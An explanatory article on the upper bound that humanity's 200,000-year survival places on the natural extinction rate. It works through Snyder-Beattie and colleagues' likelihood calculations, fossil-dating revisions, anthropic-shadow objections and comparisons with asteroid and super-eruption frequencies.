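# The upper bound on natural extinction risk from humanity's 200,000-year survival

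## How past survival limits the natural extinction rate

The upper bound on natural extinction risk is a limit on how likely it is, in any given year, that natural causes such as asteroid impacts or volcanic eruptions will end the human species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and a species that faced a high risk every year would probably not have lasted that long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, used it in his book *The Precipice* (2020) to argue that most of the risk humanity now faces comes from its own activity, with AI the largest source.

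Ord explained the idea in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humanity has survived for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of surviving one century would be 0.99, and the chance of surviving all 2,000 would be 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion. Either humanity has been extremely lucky or the natural risk is well below 1% per century.

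Natural risk here means the chance of extinction from causes that our ancestors also faced, while anthropogenic risk comes from causes that human activity creates, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) classifies risks by the origin of the hazard, so an asteroid is natural and a warhead is not. He adds that this distinction quickly blurs, because the death toll from an asteroid would depend on refuges and on how well the world's economy and infrastructure held up. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also acknowledge boundary cases, such as a disease that emerges in nature but spreads further through modern travel. In practice, "natural" is shorthand for the risks their bound covers, which are those that have stayed constant or fallen over the past few hundred thousand years.

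The bound also applies only to extinction. A catastrophe that killed nine in ten people and left the rest to recover would not affect the calculation. Ord's book deals with existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The bound is an upper limit, so the true extinction rate could be far lower.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival time instead of adding up the chances that each natural hazard would end the species, partly because those chances are so uncertain. For eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, they cite one estimate of an eruption every 1.1 million years and another of one every 17,000 years. Whether such an eruption could kill everyone is a harder question. A list of hazards might also be incomplete. Astronomers learned of gamma-ray bursts, intense beams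 of radiation from exploding or colliding stars, only because American satellites built to spot nuclear tests kept detecting flashes from other galaxies. Ord saw no particular sign that discoveries of new hazards were coming to an end. Using survival time avoids the need to estimate each hazard separately, and it accounts for unknown hazards as well as known ones because humanity has had to survive both.

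In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used humanity's age to forecast how much longer it would last, assuming that we are not observing it at a special moment. In 2009 Ronald Pisaturo re-examined past longevity as evidence for the future. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite both but only try to rule out high extinction rates and do not forecast how long humanity will last. Ord (2015), in *Will we cause our own extinction?*, had already given a rough bound, putting the total risk from natural causes below 1% per century and probably below 0.1%.

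### From a survival time to a rate

Let μ be the extinction rate, the chance per year that the species dies out, and assume for now that it never changes. The assumption has some support from the fossil record, where a constant risk fits the lifespans of a wide variety of groups fairly well. A species that faces a small risk μ each year survives one year with probability 1 − μ and t years with probability (1 − μ)^t. For small μ that is almost exactly

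P(survival to time t) = e^(−μt).

We know t, the length of humanity's track record, from fossils, but we don't know the extinction rate μ. We can use the formula to test candidate rates by calculating how probable each makes humanity's survival so far. For t = 200,000 years, the probability of survival is 0.998 if μ is 10^−8 per year (one extinction per hundred million years), and 2 in a billion if μ is 10^−4 per year, which is roughly Ord's 1% per century.

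The relative likelihood L of a rate is how probable the track record is under that rate, divided by how probable it is under a rate close to zero. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take 10^−8 as the comparison. Since the divisor is so near 1, L is in effect just e^(−μt), and taking logarithms gives

μ = ln(1/L) / t.

The upper bound on the extinction rate depends on how small L must be before a rate counts as excluded. If the threshold is L = 0.1, the bound is μ = ln(10) / 200,000 = 1.15 × 10^−5, or about 1 in 87,000 per year and 1 in 870 per century. If the threshold is one in a million, the bound is μ = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000 = 6.9 × 10^−5, or about 1 in 14,500 per year and 1 in 145 per century. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" reports this annual figure as 1 in 14,000. Because L enters only through its logarithm, a threshold 100,000 times stricter raises the bound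 only sixfold. The bound is inversely proportional to the length of the track record, so a record twice as long would halve it.

The authors repeat the calculation for three longer track records, each with an earlier starting point.

| Track record | Starting point | L = 0.1, per year | L = 0.1, per century | L = one in a million, per year | L = one in a million, per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
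| 200,000 years | Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,500 | 1 in 145 |
| 315,000 years | Early *Homo sapiens* fossils, Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 230 |
| 588,000 years | Split from the Neanderthals | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 430 |
| 2 million years | Origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 145,000 | 1 in 1,450 |

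Two of the upper bounds on natural extinction risk are easy to confuse because both contain the digits 870. The bound for *Homo sapiens* is 1 in 870 per century. The bound for the genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals and other extinct humans, is 1 in 870,000 per year, or 1 in 8,700 per century.

### Likelihood and probability

A relative likelihood of 0.1 means that a species with an extinction rate of exactly 1 in 87,000 would have had about a 10% chance of surviving as long as humanity has. It does not mean that there is a 10% chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000. Calculating that probability also requires a prior, which is a view of how plausible each rate was before considering how long humanity has survived.

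L multiplies the prior odds of a given rate against a rate near zero. If someone initially thought a rate of 1 in 14,500 per year was a thousand times more probable than a rate near zero, 200,000 years of survival should lead them to think it a thousand times less probable. Someone who started at even odds between a rate of 1 in 87,000 and a rate near zero should end at ten to one against the higher rate. The one-in-a-million threshold therefore outweighs almost any prior that gives low rates a chance, while the 0.1 threshold leaves much room for disagreement.

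Under a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, the updated probability that μ exceeds m is e^(−mt), the same expression as the likelihood L. On this prior, it is therefore correct to say that there is a 10% chance of a rate above 1 in 87,000 per year. The mean of the updated distribution is 1/t, or 1 in 200,000 per year, which is equivalent to 1 in 2,000 per century.

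Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk per century must be below roughly 1 in 2,000. This is a weaker statement than the ones in the table, because a species with a constant risk of 1 in 2,000 per century has a 37% chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. The track record is therefore only slight evidence against that rate and does not exclude it. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice*, another interview about the book, Ord said that natural risks should be below about 1 in 1,000 per century. That rate has a relative likelihood of 0.14, close to the looser of the two thresholds in the table.

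The uniform prior is odd, though. If the range stops at 1 in 100 per year, half the weight falls on rates above 1 in 200, at which a species lasts less than two centuries on average. For someone who does not know even the order of magnitude, it makes more sense to give each factor of ten the same weight, which means a prior uniform in log μ. If that prior runs from 10^−8 to 10^−2 per year, the chance that μ exceeds 1 in 87,000 is 49% before considering the track record and only about 0.6% afterwards, so the 0.1 threshold is much stronger on this prior than it sounds. The mean also falls, to around 1 in 11,000 per century, but it depends heavily on where the range begins, and a lower starting point would reduce it further.

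Baum gets a low estimate from a simpler calculation. Statisticians have proposed several formulas for estimating the failure rate of something that has never failed, and Baum quotes P = 1/(3n), where n is the number of periods without a failure. For 200,000 years this gives 1.7 × 10^−6 per year, which he rounds to 2 in a million. That is about 1 in 6,000 per century, or 1 in 5,000 if 2.5 replaces 3 in the formula. Baum notes that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a higher figure, 7 × 10^−5 per year, which is about forty times his own. He says, correctly, that the difference does not affect his argument because both rates are very low. The two figures are also defined differently. A species with an extinction rate of 1/(3n) would have a 72% chance of surviving n years, so Baum's figure is easily consistent with humanity's record. The figure of 7 × 10^−5 is the rate at which the chance of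 surviving 200,000 years falls to about one in a million.

### When the clock starts

Any starting date for humanity is a simplification. Baum notes that humans descend in an unbroken line from the first life on Earth and did not appear suddenly 200,000 years ago. Still, the survival time t is the only measurement in the formula, and palaeontologists have revised some of the relevant dates since 2019.

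The 200,000-year figure comes from fossils found at Omo Kibish in Ethiopia, for which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an age of 195,000 years. Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, have since shown that the best-known specimen, Omo I, is older. It lay beneath a thick bed of volcanic ash that was too fine-grained to date directly, so they matched the ash's chemistry to a major eruption of Shala, a volcano about 350 kilometres away. They dated crystals from the deposits there to 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000, and the fossil must be at least that old. Nobody has yet established a firm maximum age. Using 233,000 years lowers the upper bound at L = 0.1 slightly, from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 101,000 per year.

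The date of the Moroccan fossils from Jebel Irhoud is more secure than their classification. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, still treat them as the earliest *Homo sapiens*, at over 300,000 years old. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks suggested in Scientific American that the Irhoud people may simply have kept the facial shape of an older population resembling *Homo antecessor*, a species from Spain. The new fossils that Hublin and colleagues describe, from a cave in Casablanca, are about 773,000 years old, close in age to *Homo antecessor* but different in form. The team takes them as strong evidence of an African lineage ancestral to our species. That makes a continuous line through Irhoud easier to believe, though it does not settle where along the line the name *Homo sapiens* should begin. A reader who agrees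 with Hawks can start the track record at Omo Kibish instead, which shortens it by about a quarter.

Hublin and colleagues date the split from the Neanderthals to between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago, a range that includes the table's figure of 588,000. Across that range, the ceiling at L = 0.1 runs from 1 in 332,000 to 1 in 239,000 per year.

The origin of *Homo* is much less settled. In *New discoveries of Australopithecus and Homo from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia*, Villmoare, Delezene and colleagues (2026) report teeth that Hawks, in *New hominin teeth from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia*, reviews as evidence that *Homo* was already present before 2.5 million years ago, alongside the smaller-brained genus *Australopithecus*. Counting from that date gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1.1 million per year. *An identity for the inscrutable Homo habilis* (2026) argues that *Homo habilis*, long the standard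 example of an early member of the genus, does not belong in it, which could shorten the record. Towle (2026), in *Clades, Grades, and the Genus Problem*, proposes folding *Australopithecus* into *Homo*, partly on the ground that the existing boundaries do not follow lines of descent. If other researchers adopted his proposal, the track record of *Homo* would become much longer, but the risk from asteroids would be no lower.

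### Can a genus vouch for a species?

That oddity points to a weakness in the bottom row of the table. The genus *Homo* has survived for 2 million years, although *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals died out. A genus lasts as long as any of its species does, so its survival is compatible with its species dying out quite regularly.

The near-certain bounds that a genus's long record seems to offer depend on treating the genus as a single species throughout. In a toy model that allows branching, a genus starts with one species, and each species dies out at rate μ and produces new species at the same rate. The probability that at least one species is alive after time t is then 1/(1 + μt), which shrinks far more slowly than the e^(−μt) for a single species. Over 2 million years, the rate with a relative likelihood of 0.1 rises from 1 in 870,000 per year to 1 in 222,000. That is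 still tighter than the 1 in 87,000 from *Homo sapiens* alone. But at the one-in-a-million threshold, the model excludes only rates above about one half per year, too high to be a useful bound.

The lifespans of extinct human relatives call for the same caution. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. They put the median for hominins, the human branch of the ape family, at about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, a median of 620,000 years implies a risk of about 1 in 890,000 per year, and 970,000 years implies 1 in 1.4 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider these lifespans consistent with their bound. Both rates are well below 1 in 87,000, but a typical hominin species seems to have faced a risk not far below 1 in 870,000.

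The genus figure is more defensible for global hazards. An impact large enough to darken the sky everywhere would have threatened every human species at once, so the survival of any of them is evidence that such impacts are rare. Not every lost species died out from the kind of natural hazard at issue. Our own lineage probably drove some of them extinct, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note, and a species can also end by evolving into another one. But competition and disease can wipe out one species and leave a related one alive, and *Homo sapiens* is now the only living member of the genus. The rows that begin with *Homo sapiens* fossils are therefore the ones to rely on for the total natural risk to our species. Choosing a genus that happens to have survivors also introduces a bias, related to the general worry that only survivors can do this calculation.

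### If the rate has varied

Nothing so far requires the rate to have been constant in fact. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give a version in which the rate μ(s) changes over time. The probability of surviving to t becomes e^(−Θ(t)t), where

Θ(t) = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ μ(s) ds

is the average rate over the whole period. Every number in the table carries over unchanged, but as a limit on Θ, the past average, and not on the rate in any particular year.

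The current extinction rate can be much higher than the long-run average. Suppose the natural risk was close to zero for 199,000 years and then rose to 1 in 1,000 per year for the last 1,000. The average over the full period would be 1 in 200,000 per year, and a species facing those risks would have a 37% chance of surviving to the present. Its survival would therefore be unsurprising, even though the current rate would be 87 times the supposed upper bound of 1 in 87,000 per year. Ruling out such a history requires evidence about the hazards themselves. Even Baum, who thinks the argument from deep history proves much less than its users suppose, grants that it would be an unlikely coincidence for natural hazards to have intensified just as civilisation was emerging.

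## Whether the record misleads because only survivors can read it

If humanity had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be estimating its extinction rate today. The calculation so far treats 200,000 years of survival like any other measurement, so its result may be distorted by an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when data are visible only where an observer exists.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) applies this worry to events that sterilise whole planets, including vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. If vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, almost every planet would soon be dead, but anyone alive to ask about the risk would live on one of the exceptions and see an unbroken history of life. They would see the same history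 if vacuum decay were impossible, so it seems we can't use life's nearly 4 billion years on Earth to distinguish the two cases. The same reasoning would invalidate the bound for the human species, because observers always find that their ancestors survived, whatever the value of μ.

Most catastrophes might leave survivors, and for those the effect is milder. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, lets P be the chance of a huge eruption in a given period and Q the chance that humanity survives one. Among the histories that end with humans alive, the share with an eruption in that period is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, that is 1 in 11. Survivors would typically find eruptions 5.5 times rarer than they are, and this factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that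 observed frequencies systematically understate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. The title refers to the past catastrophes that cannot be discovered because they would have left no one alive.

### Evidence from the age of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence of the risk that would differ between a safe universe and a dangerous one even for survivors, and chose the date when the observers' planet formed. If sterilising events are frequent, few places stay safe long enough for observers to evolve on a late-forming planet, so most observers live on planets that formed early.

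If sterilising events strike a given place once every D years on average, the place escapes them for a time t with probability e^(−t/D). A planet that forms t_p years after the Big Bang, and whose observers take another t_o years to evolve, must be in a place that escapes for t_p + t_o years. The probability of this is e^(−t_p/D) × e^(−t_o/D). The second factor is the same for early and late planets, so the unknown time t_o does not affect the distribution of formation dates that observers see. That distribution is proportional to the ordinary distribution of formation dates, which Tegmark and Bostrom took from astrophysical simulations, multiplied by e^(−t_p/D).

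Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events happened more often than once every 1.1 billion years on average, fewer than 1 in 1,000 observers would live on a planet that formed so late. This limits the rate to no more than about one event per billion years, at 99.9% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is one per 2.5 billion years.

This ceiling is far lower than 1 in 87,000 per year, but it covers only catastrophes that permanently sterilise a planet. It excludes an impact that killed every human but left bacteria alive, and Earth's formation date provides no evidence of how often such impacts happen. A bound on human extinction risk therefore requires a different answer to the objection.

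### If observers could have come sooner

In an interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord outlined an argument that humanity's long survival is still evidence of low risk. Observers will always find that their species has survived, but the length of that survival can vary. If the risk were high, almost everyone asking about it would be asking early in their species' history. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that a much younger humanity would not have been clever enough to ask.

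Snyder-Beattie and colleagues built her point into their model. They use the word observerhood for the stage at which a species can study its own track record, and let S be the time a species takes to reach it. If T is the species' total lifespan, the corrected likelihood is

L*(μ) = P(T > t | T > S),

which is the probability of lasting longer than t, given that the species lives to reach observerhood at all. The result depends on how S varies, so the authors tried four models:

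- a single chance event with a constant rate θ per year, such as a mutation that made language possible;
- a single chance event that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population is growing;
- a sequence of k chance events, each with rate θ;
- a fixed wait of τ years, with no element of chance.

For the single event with a constant rate, the likelihood works out as

L*(μ) = e^(−μt) [1 + (μ/θ)(1 − e^(−θt))].

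When θ is large, observers appear quickly, the bracket is close to 1 and the original bound returns. The worst case comes as θ approaches zero. Then (1 − e^(−θt))/θ approaches t, and

L*(μ) → (1 + μt) e^(−μt).

This falls to 0.1 when μt is 3.89, compared with 2.30 before the correction. The bound loosens from 1 in 870 per century to about 1 in 510. It cannot loosen further, even if a species would normally need billions of years to produce a scientist.

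| Average wait for observerhood | Bound at L = 0.1, per century | Bound at L = one in a million, per century |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 870 | 1 in 145 |
| 20,000 years | 1 in 790 | 1 in 136 |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 580 | 1 in 123 |
| Limit of an endless wait | 1 in 510 | 1 in 120 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list values of θ for the two middle cases that are four times too high. The waits shown here correspond to rates of 5 × 10^−5 and 5 × 10^−6 per year, which reproduce their bounds.

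The correction for survivorship bias is small because a high extinction rate eliminates species that are slow to produce observers who can study their record. Suppose the extinction rate is 1 in 1,000 per year and a species normally takes a million years to produce such observers. Very few species would survive long enough, and those that did would have taken only about 1,000 years on average, because the slower ones would have died out first. Their scientists would typically find a record much shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

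### When the wait is nearly fixed

More steps do more damage. In the limit of very slow steps, the sequence of k events and the single event of rising likelihood (where k measures how steeply its rate climbs) lead to the same formula:

L*(μ) → e^(−μt) [1 + μt + (μt)²/2! + … + (μt)^k/k!].

This is the probability of at most k extinctions in a time t if extinctions could recur at rate μ. In effect, each step lets the species survive one extinction event. At L = 0.1, the bound becomes 1 in 380 per century for two steps, 1 in 220 for five, 1 in 130 for ten and 1 in 100 for fourteen. A long sequence of slow steps therefore weakens the bound a good deal, but gradually.

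If a species must survive a fixed τ years before it can produce observers, every species with observers has survived that long. Those years therefore carry no information about the extinction rate μ, and the likelihood is e^(−μ(t−τ)). If τ is 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 years are evidence about μ, and the upper bound at L = 0.1 rises to 1 in 43 per century. If τ is the full 200,000 years, there is no bound.

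Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it implausible that a species would need a fixed time to develop science, because chance plays some part in almost every biological and cultural process. At an extinction risk of 10^−4 per year, or about 1% per century, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 485 million, although their paper gives 1 in 200 million. They argue that if we allow for luck on that scale, we should also allow for a species that develops science unusually fast.

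At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving from year 10,000 to year 200,000 is e^−19, or about 1 in 180 million. Species that develop science within 10,000 years will therefore outnumber those that develop it at 200,000 unless the chance of developing it that early is even smaller. For science within 100,000 years, the threshold is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. This second threshold is more useful because few people have firm views about probabilities as small as 1 in 180 million. Someone who defends the assumption of a fixed 200,000-year wait for science has to hold that humans had less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of developing it in half the time they took.

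The authors ask how many steps would make a 200,000-year record typical at their near-certain ceiling of 6.9 × 10^−5 per year. If the steps are slow, surviving species reach observerhood after k/μ years on average, where k is the number of steps and μ is the extinction rate, so k = 14 gives 203,000 years. The authors report this figure for their model of a single event of rising likelihood. For the sequence of steps they report k = 16 and 190,000 years, but their formula gives about 232,000 years for 16 steps, and 14 would again be enough. With k = 14, the chance that a surviving species reached observerhood within 10,000 years is about 3 in 100 trillion, and within 100,000 years about 1%. They call this an unrealistic level of confidence in a late arrival. A 1% chance within 100,000 years is not absurd, but it is harder to accept that each of the fourteen steps would take 10 million years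 on average, as implied by the authors' step rate of θ = 10^−7 per year.

 Nothing in human history suggests that fourteen such steps lay between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first geologist.

Archaeological evidence also shows that modern behaviour, such as making symbolic art, ornaments and fine blades, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, while traces of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa go back as far as 164,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that a much faster path to observerhood was possible, since some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others. This gap is good evidence that art could have developed at very different times, but weaker evidence that the same is true of science. People began dating fossils only very recently, so most of the record lies between early art and science, and the early art does not show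 that early science was within reach.

Climate may have delayed science. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that farming began about 12,000 years ago, around the end of the last glacial period. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, dates the previous warm period to about 130,000 years ago, 70,000 years into the record. If science needs farming and farming needs a warm climate, there may have been only two warm periods in which it could have begun. But at a risk of 1% per century, a species has only about a 1 in 130,000 chance of surviving the 118,000 years between them. Even if science had just a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising in the first period, early observers would outnumber late ones by more than 100 to 1. The bound therefore holds despite a climatic barrier, unless science was almost impossible in the first period.

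### The case for no correction at all

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that all these corrections are unnecessary. He accepts that survivors tend to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would produce, but adds that survival is itself evidence of a low rate. In his view the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true rate.

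His main example, Supervolcano, uses the same P and Q as Ćirković's model. Jack knows Q and wants to estimate P by counting the eruptions in Earth's past. If Q is 0.1 and he finds one eruption in eleven periods, he can compare the hypotheses that P is 1/2 and that P is 1/11. Given that humanity survived, a single eruption is about 3.9 times as probable if P is 1/2, which is the effect that worried Ćirković. But surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times as probable if P is 1/11. Together, these favour 1/11 by 72 to 1. Jack would get the same ratio by counting eruptions and ignoring survival, because once he knows how many eruptions there were, the chance that none was fatal depends only on Q.

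The shadow is appealing largely because of an analogy with fishing. Someone whose net has six-inch holes will catch only big fish, and learns nothing about the small ones from the catch. Thomas replies that this is true only if the size of the holes doesn't depend on which fish are in the pond. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be strong evidence that there are no small fish. Jack's existence is like the designed net because he was more likely to exist if fatal eruptions are rare.

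Thomas then imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened to Earth. She can plainly treat Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. Jack knows everything she knows about Earth and differs from her only in who he is. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should bear on the rate of eruptions.

He makes the same criticism of the observerhood models. By calculating the probability of a long record given that observers arise, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the arrival of observers for granted, although it is itself evidence against a high extinction rate. We also know that observerhood came before the present, so the full evidence is T ≥ t ≥ S. Its likelihood is

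P(T ≥ t ≥ S | μ) = F_S(t) × e^(−μt),

where F_S(t) is the chance that a species which survives to t has reached observerhood by then. That factor does not depend on μ, so it cancels when we compare one extinction rate with another. The bound goes back to 1 in 870 per century, even if the wait for observerhood is fixed at 200,000 years.

Crisford (2022) had earlier reached the same cancellation in *Against Anthropic Shadow* and tested it with an imagined game of Russian roulette. There are two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If you learned nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to keep the same gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000. Jonas Moss had defended the opposite view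 in the comments but came to agree that it looked incoherent.

Will Howard raised a similar objection to Thomas in the discussion of the paper that Rose (2024) opened with *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Howard described a game in which a player reaches a decision only after a run of lucky draws, and argued that the player should therefore distrust the run as evidence. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that ordinary updating gave the best strategy.

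### Which observers to count

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he does not actively use anthropic reasoning in *The Precipice*, but that some theories of it, if true, would create problems for things he says there. These theories concern what people should infer from the fact that they exist and are who they are. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of a group of observers called the reference class.

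In the discussion on Rose's post, a commenter called trammell compared the two assumptions in a simple case where the annual risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability, and the world lasts two years at most. Under either assumption, someone in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%, the same change they would make if the event threatened nobody. If the world could last three years, self-sampling gives about 40% instead. Lukas Finnveden found a similar difference when he added a second planet. Trammell attributed these differences to the Doomsday argument, which holds that our place in history would be less surprising if few people came after us. In all these cases, survival is evidence of lower risk.

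The formula of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues fits the self-sampling view exactly. If many species have the same extinction rate and steady populations, L* is the share of all their observers who see a record longer than t. Someone who reasons as a random member of that group therefore has grounds for the correction, but someone who follows Thomas does not. In the single-event model, the correction changes the bound from 1 in 870 to 1 in 510 per century. Thomas grants that his result depends on a contested choice, which is to match his beliefs to the known chances after taking into account who he is. A self-sampler matches them beforehand.

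Crisford found that he needed two assumptions to get the full anthropic shadow, in which we learn nothing from our survival. The first is that there are a great many inhabited planets, and the second is that the reference class contains only observers at the same point in their history as we are. He could not find a good reason for such a narrow class, or a clear way to define it for aliens.

Turchin defends something close to it. He counts only "qualified observers", people who can understand the anthropic shadow, and says they have existed for about 50 years. On his view, the 2019 argument has no early observers to rely on. But that argument requires only a chance that qualified observers could have appeared sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also suggest defining observers strictly, as those able to date fossils and analyse the results. A stricter definition makes a late arrival more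 likely, which weakens the bound as extra steps do.

Turchin also argues that dangerous planets may be more common than safe ones. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of survival and ten are perfectly safe, about 100 dangerous planets and ten safe ones will end up with observers. An observer is then ten times as likely to be on a dangerous planet, but the odds were a thousand to one before taking survival into account. Survival has shifted them a hundredfold towards safety, as Thomas would expect, and they still favour danger only because the example starts with so many dangerous planets. Turchin accepts that extreme versions of the shadow fail, and suggests that a bias of perhaps a factor of ten remains. A correction of that size would move the bound from 1 in 870 to 1 in 87 per century.

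The underlying dispute about reference classes continues. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that any class broad enough for the question gives the same substantive conclusions, and that a narrower one gives wrong answers. That counts against the class the full shadow requires. But their method keeps the random sampling that Thomas rejects, and with it a mild form of the Doomsday argument.

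## Whether the old rate still holds

The bound applies today only if natural risk has not risen since our ancestors faced it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the bound against four kinds of data from outside our species' history: the extinction rates of other mammals, the lifespans of other hominin species, the frequency of known hazards and the frequency of mass extinctions. If the bound is right, species like ours should not usually die out faster than it allows, and events that could kill everyone should not happen more often than it allows. Survivorship bias is a smaller problem with these data because humans could have evolved whether or not any particular mammal species lasted.

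The table shows their figures as a chance per century, next to the two bounds at a relative likelihood of 0.1. Those bounds are 1 in 870 for *Homo sapiens* and 1 in 8,700 for the genus *Homo*.

| Event | Rate or interval | Chance per century | Below 1 in 870? | Below 1 in 8,700? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of a mammal species, highest estimate | 1.8 per million species-years | 1 in 5,600 | Yes | No |
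| Extinction of a mammal species, lower fossil estimate | 0.4 per million species-years | 1 in 25,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction of a hominin species | Median lifespan 620,000 years | 1 in 8,900 | Yes | Barely |
| The same, corrected for fossil gaps | Median lifespan 970,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Mass extinction | 18 in 541 million years | 1 in 300,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroid of 1 km or more | Every 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | Yes | No |
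| Asteroid of 5 km or more | Every 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Super-eruption, older estimate | Every 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Super-eruption, newer estimate | Every 17,000 years | 1 in 170 | No | No |
| Flood basalt (a vast, long-lasting lava flow) | Every 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nearby supernova | Every 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | Yes | Yes |

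Snyder-Beattie and colleagues call all the mammal rates consistent with their upper bound, but the highest rate is consistent only with the *Homo sapiens* bound, not with the tighter bound for the genus. At that rate, a species has a 70% chance of lasting 200,000 years and a 3% chance of lasting 2 million. The genus bound could still hold, because humans may be safer than a typical mammal given our wide range, large population and varied diet. But the mammal rates clearly support it only if the lower estimates are right. The lowest estimate, 0.023 extinctions per million species-years, comes from family trees built with molecular data, a method that other researchers have criticised.

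The hominin lifespans are a weak independent check on the genus bound because some of the same fossils supply both the lifespans and the 2-million-year record. Mass extinctions are about 350 times rarer than the *Homo sapiens* bound allows and 35 times rarer than the genus bound allows. Their rarity is reassuring about planet-wide disasters, but many species die out between mass extinctions, from competition or gradual changes in their environment.

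Asteroids of 1 km hit often enough to exceed the genus bound, although such an impact would probably leave survivors. Impacts that throw up enough dust and sulphur to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. The current asteroid risk is lower than the historical average. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids wider than 1 km, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) gives the chance of such an impact in the coming century as 1 in 120,000, about 1/24 of the long-run figure in the table.

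### Eruptions that happen too often

Super-eruptions are the hard case. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimate that eruptions of at least 1,000 gigatonnes of material happen every 17,000 years on average, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. The central rate, 5.9 × 10^−5 per year, is about five times the 1-in-87,000 bound. It is below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' near-certain bound of 6.9 × 10^−5, or roughly 1 in 14,000, although they write that it exceeds that bound too. The most frequent rate in the range would exceed it.

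Estimates of how often very large eruptions occur vary widely. *The frequency of explosive volcanic eruptions in Southeast Asia* (2015) gives a 6% chance per millennium of an eruption in the highest size class in that region, or about one every 16,000 years. That region alone would then account for Rougier's entire global rate. There is more agreement that the rate is steady. Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, found that the gaps between eruptions of similar size follow an exponential distribution in records going back more than 2 million years. A constant rate produces this pattern, so there is little reason to think that the volcanic hazard itself has grown.

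The extinction rate from eruptions is the eruption rate multiplied by f, the chance that a single eruption kills everyone. At one eruption every 17,000 years, humans would have lived through about 12 of them in 200,000 years. The chance that none was fatal to everyone is e^(−11.8f), which is about 1 in 130,000 if f is 1 and about 10% if f is 0.2. Humanity's survival is therefore evidence against an f much above 0.2, but we can't use it to tell whether f is 0.1 or 0.0001.

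Ord put f much lower. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance per century is about 1 in 200 for a super-eruption and about 1 in 10,000 for an existential catastrophe caused by one, which implies that about one super-eruption in 50 would cause such a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could end humanity.

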